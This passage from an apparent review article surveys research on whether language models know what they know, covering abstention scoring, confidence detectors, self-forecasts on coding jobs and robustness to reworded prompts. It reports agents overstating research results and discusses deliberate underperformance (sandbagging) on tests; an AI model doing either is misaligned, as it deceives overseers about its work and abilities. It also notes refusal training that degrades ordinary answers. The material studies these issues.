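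A test with outside labels gives somewhat better support. On a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, Llama's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 56 to 63, and Qwen's rose from 62 to 68. But no model can answer an unanswerable question, so recognising one shows little about where a particular model's knowledge ends.

### How often frontier models decline

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall launched in October 2026, deducts one point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining. This scoring matches Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5. The table shows the model with the highest net score and the one with the most correct answers. Some of the shares are calculated from the published scores.

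| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon gave far fewer wrong ones. Ordinary scoring would put Claude first, as would any penalty below about half a point per wrong answer.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of a model's failures that are wrong answers rather than refusals or partial answers. It is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and works out at about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On the previous version of the test, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis found was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

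Frontier models have improved quickly on this measure. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best net scores were slightly above zero, so even the leading models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The October 2026 version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The results don't separate the effect of abstention training from that of knowing more facts.

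### Predicting the label from the question

SliCK needs 170 answers and a reference answer for every question, so it can't help a user who has just asked something new. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced two signals that take less computation. For P(True), the model judges a proposed answer. P(IK), short for "I know", requires only the question. To train it, they sampled many answers to each training question and taught the model to predict the share that were right. They needed repeated sampling only to make the training labels, so the trained detector runs without it.

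*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) also presents a method that needs no training. Before a model writes anything, the method asks whether it can answer a question accurately and measures the probability of "Yes". The full version, Internal Confidence, measures this probability at many layers and at several of the question's last tokens, then takes an average that gives the most weight to the final layers and tokens.

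With Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, Internal Confidence had an AUROC of 0.647 on TriviaQA and 0.607 on a set of science questions. The plain probability of "Yes" at the last layer did just as well (0.649 and 0.613). These values are below the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues give for factual questions. Chen and colleagues used Internal Confidence to decide when a model should search for documents or pass a question to a larger model. A weak signal can still save money there, because a mistaken "no" leads only to an unnecessary search.

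Asking for confidence along with the answer can work much better. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 TriviaQA questions to models from two families and had each state a numerical confidence. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for one and 0.937 for the other, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. These figures are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight errors. Rewording the request without changing its meaning also moved 4% to 9% of the stated values across a cutoff of 0.8, even though the answers were the same.

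### Detectors in other languages

A detector trained in one language may work less well in another. In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on models' hidden states to recognise questions with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" In the layer of Qwen2.5-7B where classifiers transferred best, a classifier trained on English was 89% accurate in English and 79% accurate in Khmer.

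Much of this loss occurs because each language shifts the model's representation of a question in its own direction, although the representations are otherwise similar across languages. Xiao and colleagues measured these shifts on translated questions and corrected for them with a linear transformation, which closed most of the gap without retraining the classifier.

Their labels are very different from SliCK's, because a false premise makes a question faulty for any model, while SliCK marks the facts that one particular model lacks. A classifier could recognise every false premise and still be unable to tell whether a model knows the capital of Toledo District.

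Models don't always use information that a classifier can extract from their hidden states. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct handled 20% of the false-premise questions in Vietnamese correctly, and 44% when the prompt hinted that the premise might be false. The comparison covers only questions with a false premise, so the hint may just have made the model more likely to reject any premise, including true ones.

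### What trained confidence measures

A detector trained to predict whether a model will be right may learn to predict something else that usually goes along with being right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested this with ten open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the correct option. Its *output consistency* is

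1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model is certain of one of them. Suppose that a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is correct, but its accuracy is 97% in one case and 1% in the other.

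Yax and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each model to predict the original's accuracy from the question and its options, and then tested it on topics that it had not seen in training. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the numbers that untrained models stated in words. (Part of the difference may come from the format, since the trained copies gave their confidence through a classifier and not in words.)

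On new medical topics, though, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). On questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option, its accuracy was close to zero, but its confidence was often high and never fell below 25%, the chance level.

Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with confidence correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The test problems were multiplications by a single digit, and the training set included harder multiplications as well as additions and subtractions with equally small numbers, so the test was close to what the detector had seen. When Yax and colleagues tested arithmetic-trained detectors on science and medicine, confidence followed consistency again. Across all the test questions, confidence tended to match accuracy on questions that resembled the training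 set and consistency on the rest.

The researchers suggest that consistency transfers because a model can read it from its own internal state on any question, while accuracy has to be learned topic by topic, much as an outside observer would learn it. Another possible explanation for the arithmetic result is that the copy, trained on 108,000 practice problems, became better at arithmetic than the original and so learned to spot the original's mistakes. In either case, the skill came from training on similar questions. The study tested only fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, so larger models or ones that reason first may behave differently.

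Consistent errors are not rare. In the small trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, all three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. A detector that relies on consistency would classify these wrong answers as known, while SliCK would catch them because it compares every answer with a reference. To catch such errors without a reference answer for each new question, a developer would need to train the detector on questions similar to those users will ask.

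## How well models predict their own success

A user without a trained detector can ask the model how likely it is to succeed. Before an attempt, the model can judge only from the task, and its estimate can help the user decide whether the job is worth starting. After an attempt, the model can also check its work, so its estimate helps the user decide whether to trust the result. P(IK) is the first kind of estimate, and P(True) is the second.

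Models don't always judge their success more realistically after attempting a task. Barkan and colleagues cite two studies in which many models were more overconfident after answering questions than before. They also point out that most research on stated confidence covers estimates made after answering, often on factual questions. Their own three experiments test how well models forecast their success on whole tasks.

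### Forecasts before a coding task

BigCodeBench is a set of 1,140 Python programming tasks. Barkan and colleagues showed each task to a model and asked it to estimate, from 0% to 100%, its chance of solving the task in a single attempt. Separately, they had the model write the program and checked whether it worked. In the prompt for the estimate, they warned the model that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake.

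Every model was overconfident despite the warning. Most still did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve (AUROC above 0.5). In the Llama and GPT families, more capable models were no better calibrated than weaker ones. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and AUROC seemed to improve too. But most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

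All of these models worked without thinking. Barkan and colleagues switched it off in the models that had it, because a model could otherwise solve a short task in its hidden thinking and then report whether it had succeeded instead of forecasting. The forecast prompt didn't mention this restriction, so models that normally think may have been predicting their normal performance. That can't fully explain the overconfidence, because models with no thinking mode were overconfident too. In a later experiment, the models were told they would have no chain-of-thought, and their forecasts were still too high.

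Overconfidence has one possible benefit for safety. Researchers worry that a model might deliberately score below its true ability on a test to hide what it can do. Suppose a model wants to score 40% and believes it would get 80% of the questions right if it tried. It would try on half the questions and fail the rest on purpose. If its true success rate is 50%, it ends up with 25%, well below its target. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to undershoot by enough for testers to notice. This benefit would disappear if models became better calibrated.

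### Nine contracts in a row

Barkan and colleagues offered each model paid coding jobs in sequences of nine. The model forecast its success on each job, then accepted or declined the job. If it accepted, it wrote the program and was told whether it had gained or lost a dollar. The prompt for each new offer included the whole history, so the model could learn from it. Declined jobs gave no feedback because the model never attempted them.

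Barkan and colleagues used only the 271 tasks that every model had solved and the 193 that every model had failed. They adjusted the set slightly for two models released later. They ran each of the 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks once. Earlier results therefore did not help predict whether the next task would be solvable, beyond showing that about half of the tasks were too hard.

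A model that gives itself a probability p of success expects to earn

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1

dollars from a contract. At 80%, that is 60 cents per contract, or $5.40 over all nine. If the true success rate is 50%, the model earns nothing on average.

A model can do better by choosing more accurately or just by accepting less often. The table illustrates this with invented acceptance rates. The middle two rows show the same model with the same AUROC, about 0.7, but the bar for accepting is higher in the second of the two.

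| Policy | Solvable jobs accepted | Unsolvable jobs accepted | All jobs accepted | Profit per offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 cents |
| Low bar | 96% | 84% | 90% | 6 cents |
| High bar | 64% | 36% | 50% | 14 cents |
| Perfect forecasts | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50 cents |

The models that learned did so mostly by accepting fewer contracts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, with only slight gains in AUROC. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate and still earned roughly nothing. For several smaller models, AUROC fell with experience. All the models' forecasts still averaged above 50% at the ninth contract.

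Acceptance rates often fell much further than forecasts did. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. If a model is indifferent about a contract when its forecast is p, and its current wealth is w dollars, then

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where u is the value it places on a given amount of wealth. Suppose that a model with no money accepts only above 75%. If having nothing is worth 0 and having one dollar is worth 1, then owing a dollar must be worth −3, because 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0. Such a model would accept nearly every contract if its forecasts were all around 80%, and decline nearly every one if they fell to 70%. A small loss of confidence can therefore change its behaviour completely.

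Barkan and colleagues found that a threshold of this kind, which could vary with wealth, reproduced most of each model's decisions. They conclude that the models decide fairly rationally and lose money because their forecasts are too high. This conclusion is reasonable, but the models had to write each forecast immediately before the decision, which may have made the two agree. The prompt also told them to decline anything they weren't confident about and to be more careful after a failure. A model that followed those instructions would look risk-averse however it valued money.

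### Self-knowledge or knowledge of the task?

Every contract was for a task that either all the models could do or none could, so a model could have forecast well by estimating how hard the task was for language models in general, without any information about its own abilities. Some of the 193 tasks that no model solved may have had faulty or unclear tests, which would make failure hard to predict.

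Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a similar objection to research on whether models can report their internal states. In one kind of experiment, models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own hidden states. Classifiers given only the input did equally well, so the task didn't require access to the hidden states. Singh and colleagues argue that a test of introspection must not be solvable from the input alone.

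Applying this to forecasts would mean testing whether a model predicts its own results better than another model predicts them, using tasks on which the models differ. The contracts do not include those tasks.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which a model can either answer a question or delegate it. If the model can use its own confidence, it should delegate questions it got wrong in an earlier test more often than those it got right. The test doesn't rely on stated percentages, which may not reflect the confidence that guides the model's decisions. However, a model may also delegate a question because it looks hard, which any model could judge by reading it.

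### Forecasts during a long task

A model working on a long task can revise its forecast as it goes. To test whether this helps, Barkan and colleagues used 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, each of which requires fixing a reported problem in a software project. On each task, the model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a script. It estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after each call and again after submitting its work. The tasks were too long to solve in hidden thinking, so thinking could stay on for some models.

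A model that starts out overconfident should, on average, become less confident as evidence comes in. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Of the ten configurations tested (five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic), only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, and it was the weakest at the tasks.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the tasks but later fell below its starting value. Their confidence first rose quickly on the tasks they would solve, which helped to separate those from the rest, but then rose gradually on the tasks they would fail. Perhaps they treated having done a lot of work as a sign that the work was going well. AUROC improved for several of them when they were asked to reflect on what they had submitted, so a separate review at the end may be worthwhile.

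Most of the OpenAI models got better at predicting their own success as they worked. Only four of the ten configurations, though, had final estimates that separated successes from failures significantly better than their estimates after the first tool call. Models with thinking did no better than those without it, and sometimes worse, although Barkan and colleagues had expected thinking to help.

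### Guessing a general score

*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports the opposite error in newer models, which underestimated their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is a measure of general ability that the research group Epoch AI makes by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic's smaller tier, estimated similar scores for themselves.

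Without a system prompt (the hidden instructions that normally tell a chatbot its name), the models could also identify their family but not their tier or version. When Variengien gave them web access and a place to run code so that they could test themselves, they barely changed their estimates. Most of the change came from models that found out how recent their knowledge was and concluded that they must have been released after that date. Variengien presents these as quick experimental results, so they are best treated as preliminary.

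A model can be overconfident about individual tasks and still underestimate its general ability, because the two estimates require different information. To estimate its index score, a model has to compare itself with other models, and its training text mostly describes models older than itself. Variengien suggests that such text shapes a model's picture of itself more than the model's own behaviour does. To predict whether it will succeed at a coding task, a model can start from the task itself, which may resemble many others it has seen solved.

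A model can underestimate its overall success rate and still be overconfident on individual tasks, because the two kinds of estimate need not agree. Suppose older models solve 30% of a set of coding tasks and a new one solves 50%. If the new model predicts that it will do about as well as the older ones, its overall estimate is too low. If it also predicts an 80% chance of success on each task, those forecasts are too high on average.

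The age of the models could also explain part of the contrast. The newest models that Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and overconfidence had been falling in the Claude family. But *Blind Spots* found in 2026 that models were still overconfident about command-line jobs, which favours differences in the questions as the explanation.

### Sorting tasks into feasible and infeasible

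Some studies test only whether a model can tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones. *Defining Boundaries* (Zhang, Xu and Cai, 2024) collected 1,850 feasible tasks and 1,898 that a text-only model can't do. The infeasible ones require physical action ("Change my car tire on the side of the road"), online action such as booking a flight, input or output other than text, or self-awareness. Models rated their confidence that a task was feasible, straight away or after trying to answer it.

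| Model | AUROC before answering | AUROC after answering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.965 | 0.967 |
| LLaMA2-70b-chat | 0.927 | 0.914 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.913 | 0.910 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.858 | 0.855 |

Answering before predicting success made almost no difference, presumably because a written attempt at a task like changing a tyre adds no information to the request. GPT-4 had written the tasks, which could have given it an advantage, but its AUROC was still 0.941 on 400 tasks written by GPT-3.5.

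These scores are high because the limits are the same for every text-only model. A model can learn from its training text that language models have no hands, without knowing how good it is at programming. Some of the labels also depend on the tools available. For example, a model connected to a booking site can book a flight. If it relied on older descriptions of language models, it would turn down work it could do.

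Models often attempt requests that they can recognise as infeasible. When not prompted to consider feasibility, GPT-4o refused only about 58% of another set of infeasible requests. Fine-tuning on refusals raised LLaMA2-7b's refusal rate from 13% to 73.5%, but a judge model then rated its answers to ordinary requests less favourably. Zhang and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical words and phrases, so these rates are approximate.

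In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write tasks they considered feasible or infeasible and to give a reason for each infeasible one. Each model later received 800 of its own tasks and either answered each one or declared it infeasible. Across two prompt styles, its later judgment matched the original label 71% to 78% of the time.

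The abstract reports that even the best models are unsure of their abilities more than 80% of the time, but the results section gives 20% or more, which the data support. Even 20% overstates how often models contradicted themselves about whether a task was feasible, because the test counted a model as inconsistent if it rejected a task twice for different reasons. Like the self-knowledge test in *KnowRL*, this test measures only whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are right.

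The paper's measure of overconfidence needs similar care. A model was overconfident if it rejected a task that it had written as feasible, and conservative if it answered one that it had written as infeasible. If O and C are the rates of these two errors, the *confidence balance* is

(O − C) / max(O, C).

The overconfidence score shows the direction of a model's errors but not how common they are. A model whose errors are all overconfident scores 1, the maximum, even if it errs only once in 200 tasks. GPT-4o scored 1 on tasks that tested the limits of its skills, although its verdicts matched the original labels on 88% of them.

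### Altered versions of a model's own problems

In *Mirage of Mastery* (2025), Kale and Nadadur argue that models overestimate their reasoning because they have memorised solutions. Each of four models wrote 136 problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that it was confident of solving, and confirmed this in a second check. The researchers then made three altered versions of each problem by replacing technical terms with equivalents, translating the instructions into German, Spanish or French, changing the numbers by about 15% and reordering lists. They reasoned that a model that really knew how to solve the original should still consider the altered problem feasible.

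GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each rejected 79% of the altered problems, Mistral Large rejected 58% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected 46%. Rejection was especially common in science, where the rate for Mistral Large was 96%. Kale and Nadadur suggest that standard textbook problems and terms in science encourage memorisation.

Such large changes in verdict show that these self-assessments are unstable, but memorisation is only one possible cause. The study didn't measure whether any problem had appeared in training or report whether the models could solve the original or altered versions. If they could solve both, they were underconfident about the altered problems rather than overconfident about the originals.

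The alterations may also have broken some of the problems. Changing every number by 15% can leave percentages that no longer add up to 100 or measurements that contradict each other, and the researchers checked only a tenth of the problems by hand. The wording of the final prompt may also have affected the results, since it gave the model the option to declare a problem infeasible. Running the unaltered problems with the same prompt would control for this.

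One odd result suggests that some originals might have failed this control. The paper also measures how often any two of the four versions of a problem got different verdicts. If Mistral Large accepted every original science problem and rejected 96% of the altered ones, about half of these pairs should disagree, but the published figure is 34%. That figure may be a mistake, but it could also mean that the model rejected some of the originals when it saw them again. If so, memorisation couldn't explain why it rejected the altered versions of those problems.

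### Which dates a model's knowledge covers

A language model's ability to identify when its knowledge ends is important in finance. Analysts often test forecasting methods on past data (backtesting), but a language model can "predict" a past share price by recalling it. Analysts try to prevent this by relying on the developer's stated knowledge cutoff, asking the model what it knows, or telling it to answer as if on an earlier date.

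*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026) tests these safeguards with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, including monthly economic figures, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. Some questions ask only for the value. In others, the model chooses one of several possible values together with a claim to know it or to be guessing. The chance level is about 27%.

Most frontier models claimed to know less than they did. GPT-5 answered 76% of the questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the facts, and it was right on 61% of those it said it didn't know. If all these figures cover the same questions, the facts it said it didn't know account for 38 of the 76 percentage points (0.62 × 0.61). The other 38 points come from the facts it claimed to know, so nearly all of those claims were right.

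Correcting for chance with the formula used earlier for multiple-choice tests gives (0.61 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or about 47%. By this estimate, GPT-5 knew almost half of the facts that it said it didn't know. That is probably somewhat too high, because a model can use general knowledge of the economy to rule out some values without remembering the exact one. (The benchmark does control for values that stay the same from month to month and for outcomes that are very common.)

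Models can also make the opposite mistake about recent events. Some claimed to know facts from up to seven quarters after the point where Nie found that their knowledge ended. Such a model could give a user a cutoff date that is much too late, but also deny knowledge too often when asked about individual older facts. This may affect general self-assessment, since the models in Variengien's test used the dates of their knowledge to work out which model they might be.

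Telling a model to answer as if on an earlier date removed most of its claims to know the outcome but didn't change its accuracy, so the model was still using what it had learned. Nie therefore recommends measuring which periods a model can answer questions about, and backtesting only on periods outside them.

### Research agents that overstate their results

Coding tasks come with tests that catch unjustified claims of success. In open-ended research, an agent often has to judge its own results, and a busy user may read only its report.

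Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which agents had to invent a training method for language models. The target was the improvement from a recent method that human researchers had developed and the agents had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, but their best result reached only 15% of the human method's gain. Even so, the agents overstated their results in their write-ups.

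*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found a related weakness in AI agents. One of their recurring problems was poor judgement about what makes research good enough to publish. The agents worked on two research questions from unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each. They did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers. A second model, working with different software, failed in the same ways.

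One study covered a single target method and the other covered two papers, so this evidence can't give a rate of overstatement for research in general. An exaggerated report also isn't quite the same as an overconfident forecast. An agent may exaggerate because it misjudges its results, or because most of the papers it learned from report a success. Asking it separately for the probability that an expert would accept its main claim could help distinguish these causes. If the agent gave a low probability but still claimed a breakthrough in its paper, the problem would lie in how it writes reports, and better calibration alone wouldn't fix it.

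## How far a known label can be trusted on new questions and tasks

A model's own forecasts of what it can do are often wrong, so a developer usually has to judge its abilities from past results. A known label becomes less trustworthy when users repeat a request, reword it or ask something nobody has tested, though some of these changes matter much more than others.

### Succeeding every time

A model that succeeds in 95% of attempts has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of succeeding ten times in a row, if the attempts are independent. To have a 90% chance, it would need to succeed in about 99% of attempts.

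A run of successes is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model succeeds in all of n independent tries, the lowest success rate that the result leaves reasonably open, using the same 95% bound as for failures, is

p = 0.05^(1/n).

After ten successes in a row, the true success rate could still be as low as 74%. It takes 59 in a row to rule out rates below 95%, and 299 to rule out rates below 99%. SliCK labels a fact HighlyKnown when the model's greedy answer is right under all ten prompts, so a single fact with this label might still fail under one new prompt in four. As a group, these facts are more reliable than that, judging by how well Gekhman and colleagues' model did on them after fine-tuning.

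The chance of getting every answer right also depends on how failures are spread across questions. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly every time and gets each of the others right three times in four, for an average of 95%. If a user picks one question at random and asks it ten times, all ten answers will be right about 81% of the time, because most questions never cause an error. If the user asks ten different random questions instead, all ten answers will be right about 60% of the time.

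### Changing the wording or the request

Users rarely repeat a request word for word. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on slight variations of the same prompts. They took IFEval, a set of 541 writing requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, and added nine versions of each request. Three reworded it, three added an instruction that didn't count towards the score, and three changed the condition or the task. A model passed a request only if it met the conditions in all ten versions.

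GPT-5 met the conditions in 95.9% of the original requests, but passed all ten versions for 78.4% of them. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 58.0% and 22.2%. Dong and colleagues also had four other models answer each original request ten times. The last column of the table shows the chance of ten successes if every attempt were independent and had the success rate in the first column.

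| Model | Original, once | Original, all ten samples | All ten versions | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% | 4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% | 44% |

All four models did far better than they would have if their failures were independent, so the failures were concentrated on certain requests. But changing the prompt hurt their results more than repeating it did. A tester who only resamples one prompt will therefore overestimate how reliable the model is for users who phrase things differently.

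However, some of the ten versions are harder than the original. One original request is for a blog post of at least 400 words, and one of its variants is for around 450, which is a much narrower target. Rewording alone lowered scores less than changing the conditions did. Llama 3.3 70B met the conditions in the original and all three rewordings for 88.9% of requests, and in the original and all three versions with changed conditions for 80.6%. For GPT-5, the figures were 90.4% and 88.7%.

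A model may meet a word limit in one version of a request and miss it in another. On such requests, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 83.1% to 40.0% when it had to succeed on all ten versions, while GPT-5's fell only from 96.0% to 88.0%. The higher figures seem to be averages over all ten versions, since about 50 original requests couldn't produce a score of 83.1%. In a separate test, many of Qwen3-8B's answers failed after a change as small as "at most 600" to "at most 610" words. A single known label for "can write to a word limit" would be hard to defend for such a model.

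Faulty test items could also lower a score that requires a model to succeed on all ten versions in a set. If 1% of the versions were impossible to satisfy, even a perfect model could fail on nearly 10% of the sets. Such faults probably explain little of the drop, because Dong and colleagues screened the versions with a checker that had caught 99.9% of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made larger changes to 100 school word problems, producing 4,473 tests. The changes included rewordings, typing errors, irrelevant sentences and instructions that conflict with the problem, most of them at five levels of severity. The table shows the share of right answers. In every row but the first, tests whose text changed more carry more weight.

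| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Rewording | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Typing errors | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

Golsefid defines collapse as the first level of severity where a model's accuracy drops below 80% of its score on the unaltered problems. No model collapsed under rewording, but all four did under conflicting instructions. The standard is lenient, since o4-mini could lose more than 19 percentage points without collapsing. The conflicting instructions are also a debatable test of ability, because a model that obeys one may still be able to solve the problem. These instructions range from a mild suggestion to a supposed command from an administrator.

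Golsefid also tested the four models on unanswerable versions of the problems. When information was missing, all four noticed in 92% to 95% of cases. When the premise was impossible, three of them pointed this out only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise usually calculated an answer. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at the original problems, noticed the impossible premise in 47% of cases. A model that reliably solves a kind of problem may therefore not recognise when a new problem of that kind has no solution.

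These are averages, and an average can stay the same while individual answers change. This happened when Cheng and colleagues added exemplars to LLaMA3.1-8B's mathematics prompts. Changing the prompt can therefore change which questions are labeled known, even if the score stays the same.

### Errors on easy questions

A user might hope that a model that can handle hard questions will be safe on easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this with 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tests covered both facts and skills:

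- adding numbers of up to 100 digits
- solving anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
- naming the largest city within a given distance of another
- answering multiple-choice science questions, from basic to graduate level
- transforming information, for example by rearranging a timetable

They asked every question with 15 prompts. To measure difficulty, they surveyed people about how likely a person would be to fail. They used the answers to convert features such as the number of letters in an anagram into a score from 0 to 100. For example, unscrambling "efe" scores 18.

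Models got worse as questions got harder for people, so human difficulty is a useful guide to where they will fail. But models were not reliable even on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest questions in any of the five tests, after a correction for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions and still made mistakes on easy ones. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

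Zhou and colleagues divided answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Later models avoided far fewer questions, and wrong answers replaced many of the avoidant ones. They suggest that developers caused this shift by training models to be helpful and penalising answers that sounded uncertain. Avoidance also didn't rise reliably with difficulty, so a refusal was a poor sign of where a model's ability ended.

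The word "avoidant" makes the older models seem more careful than they were. It covers any output that doesn't answer the question, and early GPT-3 models often continued the text with something irrelevant. Errors are harder to notice when trained models give a plausible wrong answer instead, but the older models hadn't recognised the limits of their knowledge either. Trained models did improve in one way: when they avoided a question, they more often said that they didn't know.

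People did not reliably catch the models' errors. In a second survey, participants judged whether models' answers were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. Errors that people missed were rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. On hard questions, participants often accepted wrong answers even though they could tell that the questions were hard. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might do better in their own fields.

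These results come from old models. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer ones, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they picked the examples by hand, so the collection doesn't measure how common the failures are. The decline in avoidance has not continued, as Gemini 4 Carbon's results on the factual test by Artificial Analysis show.

### Predicting scores from other results

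Testing a model on everything is impractical, so researchers have tried to predict its score on one task from its scores on others. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, used 56,143 results from BIG-bench, covering 51 models and 313 tasks or subtasks. They had a small neural network predict each score from the model's family, its number of parameters, the name of the task and the number of examples in the prompt.

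They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − Σ(predicted − actual)² / Σ(average − actual)².

A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always predicts the average score gets 0. The next table also shows the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

| Results held back for testing | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 0.95 | 5 |
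| All results with three exemplars | 0.93 | 6 |
| All results of some model families on some tasks | 0.86 | 8 |
| All results of the largest GPT-3 model | 0.70 | 13 |
| All results of the largest PaLM model | 0.15 | 27 |

The test on random records was fairly easy, because the training data often included the same model on the same task with a different number of exemplars. Simply adding an average effect for each model to an average effect for each task gave an R² of 0.71. The third row of the table is a fairer test. The training data included these model families on other tasks and other families on these tasks, but never these families on these tasks, and the network's typical error was still only 8 points.

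The predictor did worst with a model larger than any from the same family in its training data, which is the case that matters most when a developer releases a new model. For the largest PaLM model, its predictions were only slightly better than guessing the average. Ye and colleagues also found that it often overestimated scores and sometimes predicted a sudden jump in ability that didn't happen.

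None of these tests involved a completely new task. The network's only information about each task was its name, so it had no basis for predicting scores on a task unless some model had already attempted it. It also predicts average scores, so a correct forecast of 70% doesn't show which questions the model will get wrong.

Running a few well-chosen tasks on a new model family can help predict how it will do on others. Ye and colleagues searched for small sets of tasks that allow this and found a set of eight that worked as well as the 24 in BIG-bench Hard. Random sets of 16 also worked as well as those 24. Diverse tasks gave better predictions, which suggests that a developer with little time should test a wide range of tasks instead of only hard ones.

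### Rating what each question demands

To predict success on an untested question, a method needs information about the question itself. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate questions by the abilities and knowledge they require. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in one version of the AIME competition, but this average doesn't indicate whether it will solve a particular easy or hard problem. Zhou and colleagues make this point about average scores, and it also applies to every label that covers a whole task.

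The method, called ADeLe, works as follows:

1. A language model rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or above. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The remaining two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves.
2. The researchers applied these ratings to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, which produced 289,944 ratings.
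3. A new model answers the questions. For each scale, its success rate at each level of demand forms a curve, and its ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
4. To judge a new question, a developer has it rated on the same scales and compares the ratings with the model's abilities. For a more precise forecast, a small program learns to predict success from the ratings, together with a measure of how easy the answer is to guess.

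Take a well-known test of whether someone understands false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look? The question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning with quantities. Now suppose that a model has an ability of 3.2 on the first scale and 4.8 on the second. Its skill with numbers can't help here, so the model should fail more often than it succeeds. If its success follows the simple curve

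P = 1 / (1 + e^(demand − ability)),

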